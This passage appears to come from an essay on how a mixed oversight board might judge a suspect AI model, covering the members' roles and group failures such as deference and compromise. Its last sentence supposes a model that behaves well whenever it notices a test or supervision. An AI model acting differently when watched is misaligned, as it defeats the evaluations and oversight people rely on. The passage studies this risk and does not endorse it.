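A mixed board could include AI researchers, a computer-security specialist, a lawyer and people with no connection to the industry. Its researchers could challenge one another's explanations. The security specialist could ask what the model could reach if it went beyond its instructions, and the lawyer could ask what the company had promised its customers. The board could also interview the developers who first raised the suspicion, without their managers present.

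But the lay members might defer to the most eminent researcher, which would turn the vote into one person's decision. Each member might assume that someone else had checked the raw results. A divided board would also be tempted by a compromise, such as releasing the model to a few customers under close supervision. That would be a sensible way to learn more about most faults, but it might not expose this one, because a model that behaves well when it notices a test might also notice the supervision and behave well until the trial ended.
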